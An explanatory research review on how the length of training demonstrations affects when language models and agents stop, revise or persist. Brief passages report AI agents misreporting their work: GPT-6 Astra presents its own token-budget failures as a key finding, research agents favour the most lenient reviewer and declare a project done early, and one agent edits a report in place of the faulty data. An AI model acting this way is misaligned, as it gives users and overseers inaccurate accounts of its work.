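Short training records support the short-data hypothesis only if a model that imitates them learns to stop early on longer tasks. Fine-tuning does teach a model something about stopping, because stopping is one of the actions it learns to reproduce. But from short, finished examples, a model could learn either to stop after a certain number of steps or to stop once it reaches the goal, and only the first rule would make it quit a long task halfway.

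### The stop action in the loss

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to what the demonstrator did. Dang and colleagues write the loss for agents as a sum over actions. If a demonstration has n turns, and the agent takes actions a₁ to aₙ after histories h₁ to hₙ, its loss is

−[log p(a₁ | h₁) + log p(a₂ | h₂) + … + log p(aₙ | hₙ)]

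The history is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and the last action, aₙ, is the stop action.

Let s(h) be the probability that the model stops after history h. To take any other action, the model must first not stop, so the probability of that action is 1 − s(h) times the probability of choosing it among the ways to continue. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the part of the loss that concerns stopping separates from the rest:

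−[log(1 − s(h₁)) + … + log(1 − s(hₙ₋₁)) + log s(hₙ)]

In each demonstration, the last turn is an example of stopping and every earlier turn is an example of continuing. If 100 demonstrations reach a point that looks the same to the model and 20 of them stop there, the loss is lowest when s is 0.2. Training therefore pushes the model towards the rate at which demonstrators stopped in the same situation. Statisticians call this rate the hazard. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines it for text as the probability that a sequence ends now, given that it has not ended before.

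In practice a model may copy this rate badly. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of imitation in which a small model answers maths problems, and a copy of it that can see the reference solution supplies the target probabilities. During training, the gap between the probabilities the two models gave the end token grew. The researchers suggest that the ordinary loss puts too little emphasis on the choice between stopping and continuing, since the end token is only one of many whose probabilities the model has to match. When they added a loss term for that choice alone and a penalty for repetition, average accuracy rose by 1.3 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on model size.

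They also examined 93 wrong answers that were shorter than the copy's own. When they removed the end token and let the copy continue, 34 of the answers (37%) became correct. This shows that these 34 answers could still be corrected, but not that the small model could have corrected them, because the copy had seen the solution.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Long histories almost never repeat exactly, so a model has to generalise from features they share. It could learn to stop after roughly a set number of turns, or to stop when the goal is met. If every demonstration takes about five turns and ends with the work complete, both rules predict the same endings, so the loss doesn't favour either.

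Varying the length of demonstrations helps, but not enough. If they take between three and seven turns, the goal rule fits better because it predicts which runs end at turn three and which at turn seven. But a mixed rule, "stop when the goal is met, and by turn eight in any case", fits just as well. Only a demonstration that continues past turn eight would contradict it. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) makes a similar theoretical point that no training length is enough without some assumption that long sequences resemble short ones, because the correct behaviour could change at any length, however large.

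The stopping rule a model learns can greatly affect how long it keeps working. Suppose a model ignores the state of the work and has the same chance of stopping at every turn, although no real model follows this rule exactly. If its demonstrations average 5 turns, one turn in 5 is a stop, so it learns a 0.2 chance of stopping. To reach turn 40, it must continue 39 times in a row, which has a probability of 0.8³⁹, or about 0.0002.

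| Average length of demonstrations | Chance of stopping at each turn | Chance of reaching turn 10 | Chance of reaching turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.0002 |
| 15.6 turns | 0.064 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 52.8 turns | 0.019 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

An agent that follows the goal rule reaches turn 40 whenever the task needs it, whatever the average length of its demonstrations. A pure turn-counter would abandon more than half of its 40-turn tasks even if its demonstrations averaged 52.8 turns.

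The two longer averages in the table come from Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. They built tasks on which a teacher model averaged 52.8 turns. They also gave the same teacher 300 tasks from each of nine other collections of command-line tasks, and its averages ranged from 3.87 to 15.6 turns. An average of 5 is therefore realistic, at least for these machine-made trajectories. Since the teacher was the same throughout, the differences in length came from the tasks.

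The constant rate overestimates how many runs in short data continue for long. In the collection with an average of 3.87 turns, only 10% of runs went past turn 5, while a constant rate with the same average would give 22%. A model that learned to count turns from this collection would therefore be even less likely to reach turn 40 than the formula suggests.

### Data that can separate the rules

To favour the goal rule, training data must include runs that continue past the usual length because work remains, and runs that end unusually early because the goal is already met, so that length doesn't reliably predict completion. The record must also contain some evidence of whether the goal is met, such as a test result.

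In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to teach coding agents to stop sooner when they kept working after their own tests had passed. They took an agent's own runs, found the point where its tests had passed twice on the same version of the code, and inserted a submission there. They then fine-tuned the agent on 215 of these stopping examples and 896 examples of carrying on at earlier points. On new tasks, the fine-tuned agent cost 30% less to run, averaged over six repetitions of the training, and solved 1.2 percentage points fewer tasks. The loss in quality is uncertain, but the agent had clearly learned to stop earlier without giving up.

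The researchers then changed where the stops appeared in the training runs. On a set of 178 tasks, the agent trained with test-based stops solved 66%. With stops at random earlier points, it solved only 2.2%, because it gave up. With stops at realistic times but not at a passing test, its success rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than with test-based stops. Fine-tuning on the same runs without inserted stops saved nothing. This is good evidence that imitation can teach either a sensible stopping rule or a very bad one, depending on where the examples end. However, it comes from one model and from runs that the researchers had edited.

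In a second harness, the evidence for stopping was not in the agent's record. The researchers placed the stops where hidden tests, which the agent never saw, first confirmed that the code was right. Stopping exactly there would have lost nothing, but the trained agent's solve rate was 4.5 points lower because it could not tell from its own history where those stops were. Human demonstrations could have the same flaw. If a contractor checks the result by eye and then submits it, the record includes the submission but not the reason for it, so the model has to rely on other cues, such as length.

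Evidence inside the record can also mislead. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to end its reasoning once its answer has stopped changing. This signal depends on the state of the work, not the length of the text, but the answer was consistently wrong at 689 of the points *Settle* labelled as good places to stop.

Filtering the training data can also distort what a model learns about when to stop. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to gather evidence by writing search queries, one at a time, until it had enough. After imitation training, the model stopped 95% of the time when the evidence was complete on one set of questions, compared with 15% for the same model with only a prompt. But when evidence was missing, it kept searching 87% of the time, compared with 96% with only a prompt. The researchers had kept an example of continuing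 only if one of the sampled queries was good enough, which removed 24,538 unfinished states but no examples of stopping. When they added training that ranked searching above stopping in unfinished states, the model kept searching 94% of the time when evidence was missing, but stopped only 43% of the time when it was complete.

### When training leaves out the end of long runs

Long runs take a lot of compute to train on and may not fit in a model's context, so developers often discard them or cut them off. The two choices have different effects. If 50 demonstration runs take 5 turns and another 50 take 50 turns, half of the runs that reach turn 5 stop there. If developers discard the long runs, every remaining run stops at turn 5, and a model that counts turns learns to do the same. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a mild filter of this kind, which removes search runs of more than 100 turns.

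If developers instead cut the long runs off at turn 10, the first ten turns of each remain as examples of continuing. The learned chance of stopping is still one half at turn 5 and zero from turn 6 to turn 10. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats limits on answer length in the same way. The recorded length is the smaller of the true length and the limit, so an answer that reaches the limit is known only to be at least that long. Cutting runs off therefore doesn't directly teach a turn-counting model to stop early.

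Cutting long examples short also means that every ending in the data comes from a short task, so the model learns what completion looks like when one file and one passing test are enough. It may then treat the same signs as completion on a much larger job. It also gets no training on anything after the cut, such as an agent discovering at turn 30 that a decision from turn 6 was wrong and going back to fix it.

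Dang and colleagues observed that agents trained on short openings stopped prematurely. The missing recoveries probably explain this better than turn-counting does. They describe agents with longer supervision moving from ending the run after a failure towards diagnosing it and trying again. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to teach recovery deliberately, by recording an agent's own errors together with a teacher's judgement of each error and its recovery.

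Dang and colleagues also analyse cutting mathematically. Suppose training covers only the first H decisions. Several models may imitate these equally well and still behave differently afterwards. The "temporal supervision bias", B(H), is how much worse than the best possible model the worst of them could be over the full task. For N trajectories, they show that with high probability (at least 1 − δ), the trained model's excess loss over the full task is at most

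B(H) + C₁ √[(C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N]

Here C(H) measures how many behaviours can be distinguished by their first H decisions, and C₁ is a constant. Longer supervision should reduce the bias, but C(H) grows because later histories are more varied, so the model needs more examples. The bound can explain why supervising more of each trajectory might help only up to a point. However, it concerns how well a model imitates the teacher in situations the teacher reached, and Dang and colleagues say it does not predict how long agents will run or how persistent they will be.

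Developers can also keep the late turns by splitting a long run into pieces. *KLong* (2026) describes overlapping pieces that all retain the start of the task. *Navalia* (2026) describes training on up to 10 new turns at a time, with the instructions and up to 20 earlier turns as context. This limit on context should make it harder for a model to learn to count turns, because turn 40 and turn 80 come with equally long histories.

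### Earlier work on end tokens

Before agents existed, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in much smaller models in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*. They trained pairs of models on short sequences, one with an end-of-sequence token after each example and one without. They then tested both on longer sequences, forcing them to continue to the correct length so that the test measured only whether the content was right. On sequences of nested brackets ten times longer than in training, models trained without the token scored up to 0.98 at choosing the right closing bracket, compared with 0.68 for models trained with it. The models that had to predict endings had organised their internal states by position in the sequence, and this broke down beyond the positions they had seen.

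In a second task, networks learned to translate commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of up to 22 actions, and were then tested on longer ones. An older type of network (an LSTM) got 16% of these right when it could stop by itself and 18% when forced to continue, but 61% when trained without the end token. Learning to stop had apparently damaged its ability to go on, as the ceiling version of the short-data hypothesis would predict. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, got 0% when it could stop and 53% when forced to continue, close to the 58% it got when trained without the end token. Its main problem was that it stopped, as the default version would predict. In German–English translation, removing the token made no consistent difference, perhaps because sentences contain other clues to their length.

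Later work also found transformers that stopped while their output was still correct. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), small transformers ended their output too early on inputs longer than those in training. When the task was to copy a sequence or flip each of its symbols, everything they wrote before stopping was correct, but when the task was to reverse the sequence, even that part was wrong. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times longer than those in training, but success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Models can also stop too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reviews a finding that models trained on long image captions tend to keep writing after they have covered everything relevant.

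These results make a learned length habit plausible, but most come from small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Today's agents are trained on many long documents before fine-tuning begins, so they may learn the goal rule more easily. They may also be able to estimate length without counting. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) predicted with near certainty after its first pass that its answer would need no more than 55 tokens, before it had settled on the words. The answer took 50 tokens. However, that model drafts all its tokens in parallel, whereas most agents write from left to right.

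### What the loss leaves out

The loss depends only on the recorded actions and the histories before them, not on how long a person took to produce them. If the records contain only finished replies, every training example ends after one attempt, with no second draft, however long the reply took to write.

Reinforcement learning can later change the stopping probabilities that imitation set, and it will raise them if the grader rewards agents for finishing early.

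## Answer length and revision after training on short answers

The clearest evidence that short training answers make a language model stop early comes from an experiment on essay length. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models, four of them commercial, for texts of a stated length, such as a 10,000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire. They used four instructions in Chinese and four in English, with six target lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. All eight models stopped at around 2,000 words, and the researchers checked that no software limit had cut the answers off. When they asked for more than 10,000 words, the average answer got shorter because the models refused more often.

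The researchers suspected the fine-tuning data. Pretraining had included much longer documents, but few fine-tuning examples ran past 2,000 words. To test this, they took 180,000 chat examples from the training data of GLM-4, a Chinese model family, and made three versions. The first left out every example with an answer above 500 words, the second those above 1,000, and the third those above 2,000. They fine-tuned the same base model, GLM-4-9B, on each version and then asked the resulting models for texts of up to 4,000 words.

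| Longest answer kept | Share of the data kept | Examples kept, approximately | Longest outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | 129,600 | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | 176,400 | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | 179,800 | About 1,800 words |

The last two versions differ by only about 3,400 examples, yet the longest outputs doubled. The few longest examples must have set the limit, because the typical example was nearly the same in both versions. The model behaved roughly as if it had learned to stop when the text was complete, or by a certain length even if it wasn't. Its pretraining on long documents did not prevent this.

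The experiment removed the long answers along with their requests, so the training data for the model with the lowest cap lacked whole kinds of writing as well as long answers. Keeping those requests and shortening their answers would have separated the two effects. The experiment also used only one, fairly small model. But the longest outputs got longer with each increase in the cap, so a limit inherited from the data is the most likely explanation.

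### Lifting the limit

The models could write 10,000 words with help, although a plain request for that length failed. Bai and colleagues built a program that prompted GPT-4o to plan an article paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then to write one paragraph at a time, given all the text so far. GPT-4o's longest texts grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Its average quality score barely changed, from 91.8 to 91.6 out of 100, but GPT-4o also assigned the scores, and some of the long texts were repetitive.

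Neither version of the short-data hypothesis predicts both results. If the model could not sustain long work, as the ceiling version holds, the program should not have helped so much. Asking for more should have been enough if stopping at 2,000 words were only a default.

The researchers then used the program to produce 6,000 demonstrations, mostly between 2,000 and 10,000 words long, and added them to the 180,000 chat examples. GLM-4-9B could then write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single answer. Without the added demonstrations, the same model had never reached a third of the requested length when asked for 4,000 words or more. Answers to short requests did not get longer, so the model had learned to fit the length to the request.

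How training weights long examples also affected results. If training averages the loss within each answer first, each token in a 10,000-token answer, including the one that ends it, counts only a twentieth as much as a token in a 500-token answer in the same batch. Bai and colleagues got worse results on long requests this way, so they averaged over all the tokens in the batch instead. A developer could therefore collect long examples and still lose much of their effect if the loss is averaged within each answer.

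Two later studies got similar improvements with less. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, examined the 6,000 examples and found that 70.9% of the requests did not specify a length. Others had answers that were far too short. One request for a 50,000-word romance, for example, had an answer of 16,199 words. Even a long answer like that demonstrates stopping early. They kept only the 666 examples whose answers came close to the requested length, and mixed them with 13,320 general ones. They started from the finished chat version of GLM-4-9B instead of the base model. Their model scored 79.9 for length and quality combined, compared with 80.5 for Bai and colleagues' model, after less than 4% as much training.

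On another model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, training on the 666 examples alone raised the score for matching the requested length from 49 to 70 out of 100. Training on the full 6,000, mixed with 180,000 general examples, raised it only to 65. Because 666 examples are unlikely to teach a model to write long articles from nothing, it is more likely that the model had most of the skill already and that the examples changed when it used the stop action.

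In the other study, *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts* (Quan, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a model produced its own long examples. One copy of a chat model wrote an answer, and a second copy lengthened it in two steps. The second copy first expanded the opening half to about the length of the whole original. The researchers cut off the last third of this expansion to avoid an abrupt conclusion, and the model continued from there through the rest of the answer. Both copies then trained on the new texts, which were about twice as long as the old ones, and the process repeated. Each round roughly doubled the length the models could produce. The team, which works on Alibaba's Qwen models, says that this raised the output length of the Qwen2.5 series from 1,000 words to 8,000.

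Quan and colleagues also tried to lengthen answers without training, by changing the settings that control how a model picks its next token, including the minimum length. People rated the resulting texts much lower once they passed 2,000 words, so stopping early was not the only problem. A model forced to continue may have already concluded its article and have no plan for the remaining words, whereas GPT-4o had a plan for every paragraph.

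### Long examples that did not help

Training on long examples doesn't always produce long answers. Bai and colleagues replaced their 6,000 machine-written examples with 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data, and had a model invent a request for each. On requests for 4,000 words or more, training on these texts was no better than adding no examples. The researchers blame messy web pages and requests that did not resemble those of real users.

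This comparison bears on the claim about working time because people had probably spent far longer on many of those web texts than GPT-4o spent on its articles, yet the model learned less about length from them. It learned more from long answers paired with requests that called for them, and no contractor had to work for hours to produce those answers.

On everyday questions, the link between training length and answer length is even looser. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. On one benchmark, Llama-2-7B then gave answers about three times as long on average as when it was trained on all 52,000, as the hypothesis would predict. But the examples in LIMA, the small hand-picked collection by Zhou and colleagues, were more than twice as long as the 1,000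 from Alpaca, and training on either set led to answers of about the same length.

Answer length also depended on the base model. After training on the same 1,000 examples, Llama-2-7B gave answers about twice as long as those from Mistral-7B. Over repeated passes through the training data, one model's answers became shorter after the early stage, while judges increasingly preferred them.

These findings are compatible with the 2,000-word limit because Bai and colleagues measured the most a model would write when asked for a very long answer, while Zhao and colleagues measured how much a model wrote when nobody specified a length. The longest training examples can set the maximum length of a model's answers without determining their average length.

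Models also differed in whether a prompt could overcome the habit of writing short answers. Zhao and colleagues got longer answers from some Mistral-7B models by asking for a certain number of paragraphs, but no prompt they tried worked on Llama-2-7B.

The 2,000-word limit applies to the models of 2024. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026, can produce up to 128,000 tokens in one output, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. That is about 96,000 words, at three-quarters of a word per token. This is the maximum the software allows, and the models may write much less, as the commercial models of 2024 generally did. But Qwen2.5 had already reached 8,000 words by the end of 2024, and reinforcement learning has since given developers another way to get long outputs.

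### From one answer to a whole task

A model ends both an essay and an agent run with a stop action, and fine-tuning adjusts the probability of that action in the same way in both cases. If a few thousand examples can determine where essays end, training on short trajectories may plausibly affect where agent runs end. The comparison needs care for two reasons.

The first is that an agent's run consists of many outputs. After each one, the agent receives something new, such as a test result or a reply from an insurer, which may show that work remains. A limit on the length of one message need not limit the number of messages. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 words, despite its usual limit of 2,000 words per output, because a program kept calling it. The program also decided when the article was finished, so GPT-4o never had to judge whether the work was done, which is what agents get wrong when they stop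 early.

Second, the essay requests specified a word count. A model can learn to keep writing until it roughly reaches that count, and 666 well-matched examples were enough to teach much of this. A request to fix a program or arrange a new walker has no such target. The agent has to work out what counts as finished, and it may get this wrong however long its training examples were.

The essay experiments are therefore strong evidence that a model can learn a length limit for single answers by imitating its training data, but only suggestive evidence that the same happens in agents' runs. They are even weaker evidence about revision, because a model that writes 10,000 words in one pass has still written only a first draft.

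### Training on drafts and revisions

In most of this work, revision happened while researchers were preparing the data, and they didn't train the final model on the revision steps. Quan and colleagues extended each answer up to three times per round, but trained the copy of the model that writes answers only on the request and the last version. Bai and colleagues joined GPT-4o's separate paragraphs into one text and removed labels such as "paragraph 1". Newman complained that models are trained on the finished product without the process behind it.

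Training on revised answers can improve a model's answers even when the training data leaves out the revision process. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise each of their 1,000 long answers and then write a better one. They fine-tuned models on the better versions, without the criticism. On a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, and Mistral-7B's from 7.1% to 11.7%. Llama-2-7B's answers stayed about the same length. The models had learned to write better first attempts, but not to revise them. This is preferable for a user with a simple question, since one good answer is quicker to produce than three drafts.

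Training a model on part of the writing process made less difference. Bai and colleagues trained a version of their model to write a plan before the article. Its length score rose from 78.6 to 80.9, and its quality score fell from 82.3 to 81.8. They suggest the model had already learned to plan without writing the plan down. A plan also covers only the start of the process, and these examples contained no mistakes for the model to find and correct.

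Quan and colleagues trained one copy of the model to lengthen answers, using examples that each contained a request, a draft and a longer version. They deleted 15% of the draft's lines at random, so that the model had to fill in missing information as well as pad out what was there. But they kept an extension only if it was at least 20% longer than the original, and discarded shorter results more often than longer ones. Their other filters screened for repetition, missing endings and stray words in other languages, but did not check whether the new version was more accurate. This teaches a model to expand a text. Good revision often means cutting a paragraph or abandoning an argument, and the length filter would have discarded such edits.

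Training on human edits doesn't reliably teach a model to revise either, as Nvidia's model trained on them often just copied the draft. Luo and colleagues had more success training on a stronger model's checks and repairs. Those checks could reveal errors, so the model could learn the purpose of a revision. This suggests that records containing a reason to revise are more useful than records that are merely long or polished.

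### Whether models revise without being told

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six current models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference could explain the lack of revision even without short training examples, since a model that already rates its first attempt highly has little reason to write a second.

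Relying on a first attempt is sometimes reasonable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round of the same project covered six models and 11 tasks.

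In the same round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Unless GPT-6 Astra had recognised the mistake, another draft would have improved the writing but left the false result in place.

Some models keep revising after their work has stopped improving. In a test by the startup TryAI, four models copied paintings using simple drawing tools and could stop at any point to compare the canvas with the original. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that in all eight scored runs, the final drawing scored lower than an earlier version. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times, reached its best score at around the fifth attempt, and then made the picture worse. This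 was a small, informal test, and drawing is an unusual task for a language model. But the models checked their work repeatedly, which is hard to explain if training has left them with a general habit of answering in one go.

Telling a model to revise sometimes helps. In *replacing casey with claude*, a journalist at the newsletter Platformer describes having Claude write a column in a colleague's style, then telling it to compare its mediocre attempt with real columns. The journalist calls the resulting critique surprisingly good. This is a single anecdote, and a good critique doesn't guarantee a good second draft, but it fits the default version of the hypothesis because the model could assess its work but didn't until asked.

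In a longer test with a worse outcome, researchers from Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions gave agents six days and $3,000 to answer research questions from unpublished conference papers. They told the agents to review their own drafts using a second agent and outside reviewing tools. The original papers' authors graded two of the agents' papers and rejected both, as R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers call their findings tentative and say they are working on a larger sample and newer models.

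Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its reviews identified many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents largely failed to fix these problems and continued with unpromising lines of research. When the reviewing tools disagreed, they gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Both agents used less than half their budget, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline. A habit of delivering first attempts can't explain this behavior, because the agents kept revising the paper when the research itself needed to change.

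## Training agents on long synthetic trajectories

Three studies from 2026 found that agents trained to imitate longer trajectories finish more tasks, and that some work for many more hours before they stop. These studies are the closest equivalent for agents of the essay-length experiments. They are good evidence that demonstrations can make an agent more persistent, but weaker evidence that short demonstrations cause early stopping, because the agents with longer training data also had more text to learn from and, in two of the studies, new kinds of work to imitate.

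Models produced all of these trajectories, and none of the studies varied how long a person worked. The studies can therefore show whether agents pick up habits from long trajectories, but not whether contractors' hours matter.

### How the trajectories are made

The process starts with a task generator. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes one that rewrites existing benchmark problems as command-line tasks and builds new tasks from seed material and a list of skills. A strong model, the teacher, attempts each task. After some filtering, another model, the student, learns to imitate the teacher.

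Tasks that require long work are hard to generate. Zou and colleagues, who built a task-generating system called TerminalHorizon, give the example of calibrating data from a radio telescope. In the first version, the supplied software already did the numerical fitting, so a test agent only had to run it. The system compared what the agent did with the intended work and removed the fitting routines. The next test agent had to write its own, and revised them when it saw large errors. TerminalHorizon then lengthens finished tasks by adding requirements that depend on earlier results. *SearchArt* describes a similar effort for search agents. It starts from obscure subjects that a model is unlikely to know from memory and favours questions whose evidence is scattered across many sources.

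Developers also filter the trajectories in different ways. *KLong* selected runs by their quality and a judge model's score. Zou and colleagues ignored the final score and kept failed runs that showed useful diagnosis and recovery. Their filter removed only 7% of the runs, and the teacher passed half of a sample of 100 tasks, so nearly half of the training runs probably failed. A failed run that ends with a submission is an example of declaring faulty work finished.

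*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes a filter that selects directly for persistence and also drops runs in which the agent ignores error messages or assumes success without checking. A student trained on the remaining runs might become persistent because of the filter, regardless of how long the runs are.

### The same trajectories cut at four lengths

Dang and colleagues came closest to changing only the length of the training trajectories. They used 59,407 completed trajectories, all produced by DeepSeek-V3.2, to train four copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. They trained one copy on the first 4,096 tokens of each trajectory and the others on the first 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 (4K, 8K, 12K and 16K). Each copy then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench, a standard set of command-line tasks, eight times.

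| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Hours of training | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Success rose up to 12K and then levelled off. The pattern was the same on two other benchmarks, with 44, 55, 65 and 64 successes on one and 96, 118, 139 and 137 on the other.

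Dang and colleagues attribute this to the shift described earlier, from ending the run after a failure to diagnosing the failure and trying again. They add that the 16K agent sometimes carries on when it should stop. They inferred the shift from the successful runs, the error messages in the logs and a reading of individual runs, but did not count how often agents stopped with work unfinished and time left.

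The counts give mixed support. A program searched the logs of successful runs for error messages. Successes with an error rose by about a third, from 61 at 4K to 83 at 16K, but successes without one rose by more than half, from 17 to 27, so the gain was not concentrated in recovery. A manual classification of 36 tasks, based on whether the agent had avoided the main pitfall or hit it and recovered, gave the opposite result. Recoveries rose by more than half, from 27 to 42, while avoided pitfalls rose by less than a third, from 42 to 54. Neither count includes agents that quit after an error, because both cover only successful runs.

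The run lengths don't suggest a simple habit of quitting either. The 12K agent had the shortest successful runs, averaging 10.8 turns. On a task involving the text editor Vim, the 4K agent's runs averaged 28.3 turns, longer than those of the other three agents. The 4K agent had also seen fewer examples of stopping, because about 39,000 of the trajectories continued past 8K tokens and cutting them at 4K removed their stop actions. If it did quit more often, the cause was not a larger number of stopping examples.

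The clearest evidence of better recovery comes from a task to modernise the build of an old Fortran program. The build has to fail before an agent can repair it, so every success involves recovering from a failure. Successes rose from two in eight at 4K to three at 8K and 12K, and seven at 16K. The 16K agent's runs were shorter than the 8K agent's (12.9 turns against 15.5), so it did better through better-aimed repairs rather than more attempts.

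On another task, the 4K agent had to fix a program that collects data from a website, and it never recovered after seeing the bug. In some runs it dismissed the bug as acceptable behaviour. In others it edited the report instead of the faulty data behind it, or spent its remaining budget on an unrelated error. These failures look more like poor diagnosis than a reluctance to continue.

### Over-persistence and the limits of longer training

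Over-persistence means continuing to work when it no longer helps. On the website task, the 8K agent succeeded in all eight attempts and the 16K agent in five. In several failed runs, the 16K agent had a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem, and either repeated the same fix or broke the program. On the Vim task, the 8K agent succeeded five times and averaged 13 turns per run, while the 16K agent succeeded three times and averaged 23.1.

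These examples make over-persistence plausible, but the numbers behind them are small. Dang and colleagues warn that a difference of one or two successes on a single task may be noise. Their margins of error cover repeated testing of the trained agents, but not repeated training, which could also change the results. The website task does not show a steady decline with length, since the 12K agent succeeded only three times. In some failed runs on that task, the 16K agent stopped too early, after a superficial check that missed serious defects. An agent that stops too late in one run and too early in another probably cannot reliably tell whether the work is finished.

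The levelling-off is consistent with the mathematical bound introduced earlier, which weighs the temporal supervision bias B(H) against an estimation term, ε(H), for the difficulty of learning from longer supervision. If T is the full length of the task, stopping supervision at decision H gives a better guarantee than training on everything when

B(H) < ε(T) − ε(H)

Cutting trajectories is better when losing the discarded information does less harm than the difficulty it avoids. The estimation term is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of trajectories, so four times as many trajectories would halve it. Under the assumptions in the analysis, more data moves the best cutoff later or leaves it where it was. The plateau at 12K may therefore reflect how much data this small model had, and 12K may not be the best length for other agents.

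The bound can't be used to work out how long training trajectories should be in practice, because it includes a factor for how much a small error on the supervised opening can grow over the rest of the task, and this factor could be very large. But measurements on the trained models fit the general idea. The 12K agent predicted complete 16K stretches better than the 8K agent did, and the later parts of trajectories were harder to predict even when training had included them.

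This led Dang and colleagues to train in two stages. They first trained an agent at 8K, then measured the probability it assigned to the rest of each longer trajectory. They trained it further, up to 12K or 16K, on the trajectories with the most probable continuations. Keeping the top 75% at 16K raised successful attempts from 110 to 126. Keeping the top half gave 122 and cut total training time by 23% compared with training on everything at once.

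Most of that gain came from training in two stages, not from selecting trajectories. The agent reached 123 successes when the second stage used all the eligible trajectories, and 122 when it used a random 75%. The second stage also gave the model two extra passes over long trajectories. Selection mattered more at 12K, when only a quarter of the trajectories remained. The most probable quarter gave 125 successes, a random quarter 116, and the least probable quarter 108. Those three agents trained on the same number of long trajectories, so the choice of trajectories can matter independently of their number.

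### From an hour and a half to nine hours

Much longer trajectories produced a much larger change in how long agents worked. *KLong* trained an agent to reproduce the code behind machine-learning papers. Training started from a version of GLM-4.5-Air already fine-tuned on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and search. It used thousands of paper-reproduction runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each split into pieces that fitted the model's context. On PaperBench, which tests this kind of work, the average run grew from 114.9 to 732.7 turns and from 1.52 to 8.88 hours. The average score rose from 38.63 to 55.92 out of 100.

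The prompt allowed 12 hours and included the instruction "Keep working until the time limit expires." If the original model ended its own runs after an hour and a half, a plain instruction was not enough to overcome the habit of stopping early, which contradicts the default version of the short-data hypothesis. But KLong does not report how those runs ended. Some may have broken down, since the original model scored 0 on one paper and 1.89 on another.

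The harness also blocked the tool for finishing a task during the early part of a run. If both models used this harness, the block can't explain the difference between them, but it makes the turn counts a poor guide to when either model would otherwise have stopped. The block may also have kept early endings out of the teacher's trajectories. Changing a harness can alter when agents stop without retraining, so a clean test of training would leave the finishing tool available throughout.

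Like the test, the training tasks asked an agent to read a paper and reproduce its main results, so the student could learn how to do the work as well as how long to keep at it. PaperBench gives partial credit for each part of a paper, and the version used here does not run the code, so an agent that keeps writing relevant code can keep gaining points. With the extra hours, scores rose on 15 of the 20 papers and fell on the other five. Reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits later raised the average score to 62.59.

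Even with these problems, the experiment is evidence against a fixed ceiling on how long a model can work. The additional training used long runs split into pieces, so no single training example had to contain a whole run. The student still learned to keep working for nearly nine hours. However, it needed new training data to do so, as the ceiling version predicts.

### Fifty turns instead of ten

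Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 of their long trajectories. The table shows their comparison of turn counts and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores they list for models trained on each collection.

| Collection | Average turns | 90% of runs had at most | Training trajectories | Model before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 3.9 | 5 turns | – | – | – |
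| Terminal-Lego | 4.5 | 7 turns | 15,400 | Qwen3-32B | 24.3% |
| FACET | 9.4 | 13 turns | – | – | – |
| TMax | 9.7 | 14 turns | 16,500 | Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% |
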